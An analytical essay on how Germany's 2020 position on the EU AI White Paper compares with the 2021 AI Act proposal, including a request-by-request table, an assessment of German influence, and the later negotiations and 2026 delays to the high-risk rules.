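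The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It defines software as a product and leaves the burden of proof with the claimant. But courts must presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and faces excessive difficulties in proving it, which is close to what Berlin had opposed. The European Commission's 2022 proposal for an AI liability directive would have eased the burden of proof further. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reported that the Commission expected "no foreseeable agreement" on the proposal. The Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.

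## How far the statement shaped the 2021 AI Act proposal

The European Commission published its draft AI Act, the *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, on 21 April 2021, almost ten months after the first press reports on the German statement. The draft contains several rules that the German Federal Government had requested and that were not in the White Paper, such as a register of high-risk systems. It also drops the two-part test. But it does not create a middle risk class with substantial duties of its own, so it only partly meets the government's main request.

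The table compares the government's requests with the draft. "Met" means the draft has a rule of the kind the government wanted, even if some details differ.

| Berlin's request | 2021 proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of AI that covers as many applications as possible | Broad definition with a list of techniques (Article 3, Annex I) | Met |
| More than two risk classes, with suitable requirements for each | Bans, high-risk duties, a few transparency duties, and no new duties for other systems (Articles 5, 6 and 52) | Partly met |
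| Reconsideration of the two-part test | AI in certain regulated products, plus a list of uses (Article 6, Annexes II and III) | Met |
| Grading by the amount and likelihood of damage | Severity and probability as criteria for adding uses to the list (Article 7) | Partly met |
| Explicit recognition of climate and environment | Only health, safety and fundamental rights as grounds for classification (Article 7) | Not met |
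| A review of possible bans | Four prohibited practices (Article 5) | Met |
| A review of binding rules on energy efficiency | Voluntary commitments on sustainability (Article 69) | Not met |
| Requirements for test data as well as training data | Quality criteria for training, validation and testing data (Article 10) | Met |
| A mandatory high standard of IT security | Mandatory cybersecurity at an "appropriate" level (Article 15) | Met |
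| An objective conformity assessment | Internal checks by the provider for most listed uses (Article 43) | Partly met |
| Exceptions for research | Regulatory sandboxes, but no general exemption (Article 53) | Partly met |
| An emergency clause | Temporary authorisation before the assessment is complete (Article 47) | Met |
| Possible duties to tell people that they are dealing with AI | Mandatory disclosure (Article 52) | Met |
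| A register, with one central body for the security agencies | Public EU database for listed uses, without such a body (Article 60) | Partly met |
| Incident reporting | Duty to report within 15 days (Article 62) | Met |
| A voluntary label that expires, with penalties for misuse | Voluntary codes of conduct without a label (Article 69) | Not met |

### More classes, but no middle one

The White Paper had two risk classes. In the memorandum accompanying the draft, the European Commission distinguished three: unacceptable risk, high risk, and low or minimal risk. On its website, the Commission lists four, because it separates "limited" from "minimal" risk.

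Article 5 prohibited four practices. Two were forms of manipulation likely to cause physical or psychological harm, either through techniques people do not notice or by exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. The third was social scoring, in which public authorities rate people's trustworthiness by their behaviour and then treat them worse in unrelated situations or out of proportion to what they did. The fourth was police use of real-time remote biometric identification in public places. The European Commission allowed this only to find victims of crime or people suspected of serious crimes, or to avert a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life.

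The German government had left open whether to ban remote biometric identification, and the draft did not settle the question either. Its ban did not cover private companies or police searches of recorded footage, although the systems involved would be high-risk. The duties for high-risk systems begin when a provider puts a system on the market, so they would probably also cover the sale of identification apps to consumers, where the government had seen a gap.

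The "limited risk" level consists of the transparency duties in Article 52. Providers must design systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Users of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by bodily features must inform those affected, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must label it. The exceptions are mainly for law enforcement.

The transparency duties in Article 52 depend on what a system does, not on how much damage it could cause. A system that is also high-risk must meet both sets of duties. Article 52 therefore adds a few specific obligations but does not really create a middle class in the sense of the German statement. An insurer's system that monitors drivers and adjusts their premiums, similar to one of vzbv's examples, was not on the high-risk list and would not normally trigger a transparency duty, so it would face no new requirements.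 The proposal thus left open the gap below the high-risk threshold that Berlin had criticised.

The European Commission does not seem to have tested a middle class. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the draft, compares the likely effects of different versions of the law. The memorandum lists them:

- Option 1 was a voluntary labelling scheme.
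- Option 2 was a separate approach for each sector.
- Option 3 was a law for all sectors with mandatory requirements for high-risk AI only.
- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for other AI.
- Option 4 was a law with mandatory requirements for all AI, whatever the risk.

The European Commission chose option 3+ and argued that it would keep compliance costs to a minimum. None of the options had lighter binding duties for moderately risky systems, so the impact assessment cannot show whether Germany's model would have been worse. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of Commission impact assessments, gave this one a negative opinion after a meeting on 16 December 2020. It approved a substantially revised version on 21 March 2021, a month before publication.

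### High risk without the two-part test

Under Article 6, AI was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needed an independent check under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. AI was also high-risk if its use was listed in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes.

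Some of these areas resemble the White Paper's sectors, but the list classifies systems by their use. Recruitment, which the White Paper had to treat as an exception, became an ordinary entry. Credit scoring is also listed, whatever the company's industry, so the online furniture shop from the earlier example would have a high-risk system unless it was a small provider that had put the system into service for its own use.

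A trace of the sector list remains in Article 7. The European Commission could add uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight areas. To add a risky use outside them, the European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the law. Software that judges the trustworthiness of holiday guests, another of vzbv's examples, would probably require such an amendment.

The European Commission could add a use to the list only if it found that the risk was at least equal to that of a use already listed, "in respect of its severity and probability of occurrence". The German government had wanted to grade risks by the same two factors. The Commission would also have to consider how many people the system could harm, how far they depend on its results, whether the harm is reversible and whether existing law offers a remedy. The criteria do not include a system's benefits, which the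 German government had wanted the classification to reflect.

A company would not have to assess severity and probability itself, because it could look up its product on the proposal's list of high-risk uses. This suits the German government's wish for a scheme that is easy to use. But the two criteria then determine only whether a use is listed, and every listed use faces the same duties.

Only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights counted towards classifying a system as high-risk. Some of the other interests on Germany's list could matter indirectly, since the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and has an article on the environment. But a system could not become high-risk just because it wasted large amounts of energy. Elsewhere, the draft required companies to report incidents involving serious environmental damage and allowed emergency authorisations for environmental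 protection. The title of the eighth high-risk area mentioned democratic processes, but the only use listed there was assistance to courts.

### The duties for high-risk systems

Article 10's data rules are very close to the German statement. The draft required training, validation and testing data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", which covers all four of the government's quality criteria except timeliness. Both texts also relate these qualities to a system's purpose and setting. The government had worried about a duty to cover every dangerous scenario, and Article 9 limited risk management to known and foreseeable risks, including foreseeable misuse.

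The draft matched the German government's requests less closely on record-keeping. Article 50 required providers to keep their documentation for ten years, which met the government's request for a definite period. But it did not list the data sets themselves, which the government had wanted companies to keep at least for law enforcement.

Article 15 of the proposal required protection against attackers who corrupt the training data or feed a system inputs designed to mislead it. The German government had also mentioned attackers who extract data, but the article does not mention them.

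The emergency clause in Article 47 is stricter than the one Germany had suggested. A market surveillance authority could temporarily allow a system onto the market before its conformity assessment was complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The authority would first have to conclude that the system met the high-risk requirements, and other member states and the European Commission could object within 15 days.

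The German government had asked for an "objective" conformity assessment. The European Commission let providers assess their own systems for most uses in Annex III, arguing that the expertise for outside audits was still developing. The main exception was remote biometric identification. Providers can be thorough in checking their own systems, but they have an interest in the result. More than half of the consultation respondents who commented on enforcement, especially business associations, had favoured self-assessment combined with later checks by authorities.

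The draft required providers to register their Annex III systems in a public EU database. AI in regulated products would not be included. The database also would not show which police force or company had bought a system, because only providers had to register. The European Commission would run the database for all sectors, so the draft did not include the separate registration body that Germany wanted for its security agencies.

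The reporting duty in Article 62 covered accidents as well as malfunctions that breached obligations protecting fundamental rights, such as a recruitment system unlawfully rejecting women.

The European Commission replaced the voluntary label with codes of conduct, which companies could write themselves.

### Evidence for and against German influence

Many of the matches between the statement and the proposal are weak evidence of influence, because the European Commission had already planned similar rules in the White Paper and the German government agreed with them. The bans, the database, the reporting duty and the emergency clause are better evidence, since none of these was in the White Paper.

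Three of these ideas have another likely source, the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already contained a database, a 15-day deadline for reporting serious incidents and a derogation for urgent cases. The 2021 proposal refers to that derogation in its own emergency clause, and its wording on the reporting deadline is nearly the same as the regulation's. Officials in Brussels were writing a product safety law and could have taken all three ideas from the regulation without reading the German statement.

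The bans also had earlier supporters. The High-Level Expert Group on AI had called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals in 2019, and the Data Ethics Commission had recommended bans too. The European Commission certainly knew of the latter's five-level scheme, because a supporting study it published for the impact assessment has a section on the scheme. The section is only about a page long, but the scheme was the only one from an EU member state covered alongside policies in Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. German ideas may therefore have influenced the draft more through the Data Ethics Commission than through the government.

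Germany's presidency of the Council, from July to December 2020, gave the government another opportunity to influence the proposal, although the Commission still drafted it. On 21 October 2020, the presidency published conclusions on AI and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. These called for action on opaque, complex, biased and partly unpredictable AI systems, to make them compatible with fundamental rights and ensure that people can enforce their rights. The presidency issued the conclusions in its own name rather than the Council's because Poland objected to the term "gender equality". The Commission cited them in its memorandum as political background.

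In the same passage, the European Commission cited the heads of government, who had asked in early October for it to be made clear which AI applications are high-risk. It also said that the proposal took into account a European Parliament resolution of 20 October, which included a complete draft law on AI ethics. The memorandum does not mention the German statement. The statement may still have influenced the proposal, since the Commission rarely credits individual governments, but the only evidence for this is the similarity between the texts.

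The European Commission's consultation on the White Paper received 1,215 contributions, and most respondents supported a risk-based approach. According to the Commission's summary, about 43 percent wanted to limit new mandatory requirements to high-risk applications, while about 31 percent doubted that limit. Among businesses, about 55 percent supported it. Many respondents therefore shared Germany's doubts about the White Paper's two classes, but more favoured the limit, and the final choice of option 3+ was closer to what businesses wanted.

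The definition of AI better supports the view that Germany influenced the proposal. According to the memorandum, stakeholders mostly asked for a narrow definition, but the Commission chose a broad one that included statistical methods as well as machine learning, as the German government would have preferred. Even here the government was not alone, because vzbv had also wanted a broad definition.

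In October 2020, fourteen member states, including France, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain, published a joint paper in favour of lighter regulation. They preferred to supplement existing law with voluntary measures, such as self-regulation and labelling, and wanted to keep the high-risk class small. Germany did not sign the paper. More than half of the member states had thus opposed the kind of extension that Germany wanted, which may help explain why the draft had new bans and a register but no middle risk class.

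There is also little sign that the German government pressed its main request in public as the draft approached. On 9 March 2021, the federal government answered a resolution by the Bundesrat, which represents the German states (Bundesregierung, 2021). It repeated several passages from its 2020 statement, including its support for common principles and its warning against excessive burdens on small firms. It did not repeat its requests for more than two risk classes, the register or the incident reports, and it described the Data Ethics Commission's recommendations only as ideas that could be taken up where appropriate. The government may have raised these points in private, but its public position six weeks before the proposal was published was milder than in 2020.

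The evidence best fits a modest role for Germany. The government of the largest member state made the same criticisms of the two-part test as consumer groups, the European Economic and Social Committee and even parts of industry. That probably made the test harder to defend, but the German statement is much less likely to have been the decisive reason for any particular article.

### Germany and the AI Act after 2021

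Germany was slow to comment once negotiations in the Council began. The Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Articles 1-29, Annexes I-IV)* (2021) lists comments from 17 member states as of 18 November, more than three weeks after the deadline, but none from Germany. Germany had elected a new parliament in September and was still forming a government.

The new coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats supported the AI Act and a risk-based approach with several levels. In their coalition agreement, the parties went further than the 2020 statement by calling for EU law to rule out biometric recognition in public places and automated scoring by the state. They also wanted to avoid advance regulation that hinders innovation.

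This second aim became more prominent in 2023, when Germany, France and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and proposed codes of conduct instead. Although Germany had doubted in 2020 that existing law was enough for AI below the high-risk threshold, it now supported self-regulation for models that companies could build into products of every risk class.

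Germany accepted the final compromise in February 2024, and the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The legislators kept the draft's basic structure and added binding rules for general-purpose models. They also added some uses relevant to the 2020 debate to Annex III, including life and health insurance pricing and systems meant to influence elections. Climate damage is still not a separate ground for classifying a system as high-risk.

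The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. At a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025, Germany and France called for a 12-month delay. The European Commission proposed a longer one the next day, as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the rules and weaken some of them for industry, as Köver reported in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie* (2026). The European Parliament's June press release, *AI Act* (2026), announced Parliament's approval and stressed that the amendments keep the risk-based approach.

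Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, reports that the duties for the uses listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2028. *EU AI Act implementation*, a summary from the ALFIE research project, adds that the package simplifies obligations for smaller organisations and extends the bans to AI for making intimate deepfakes without consent. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes mostly cosmetic. Raposo thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only given itself more time.
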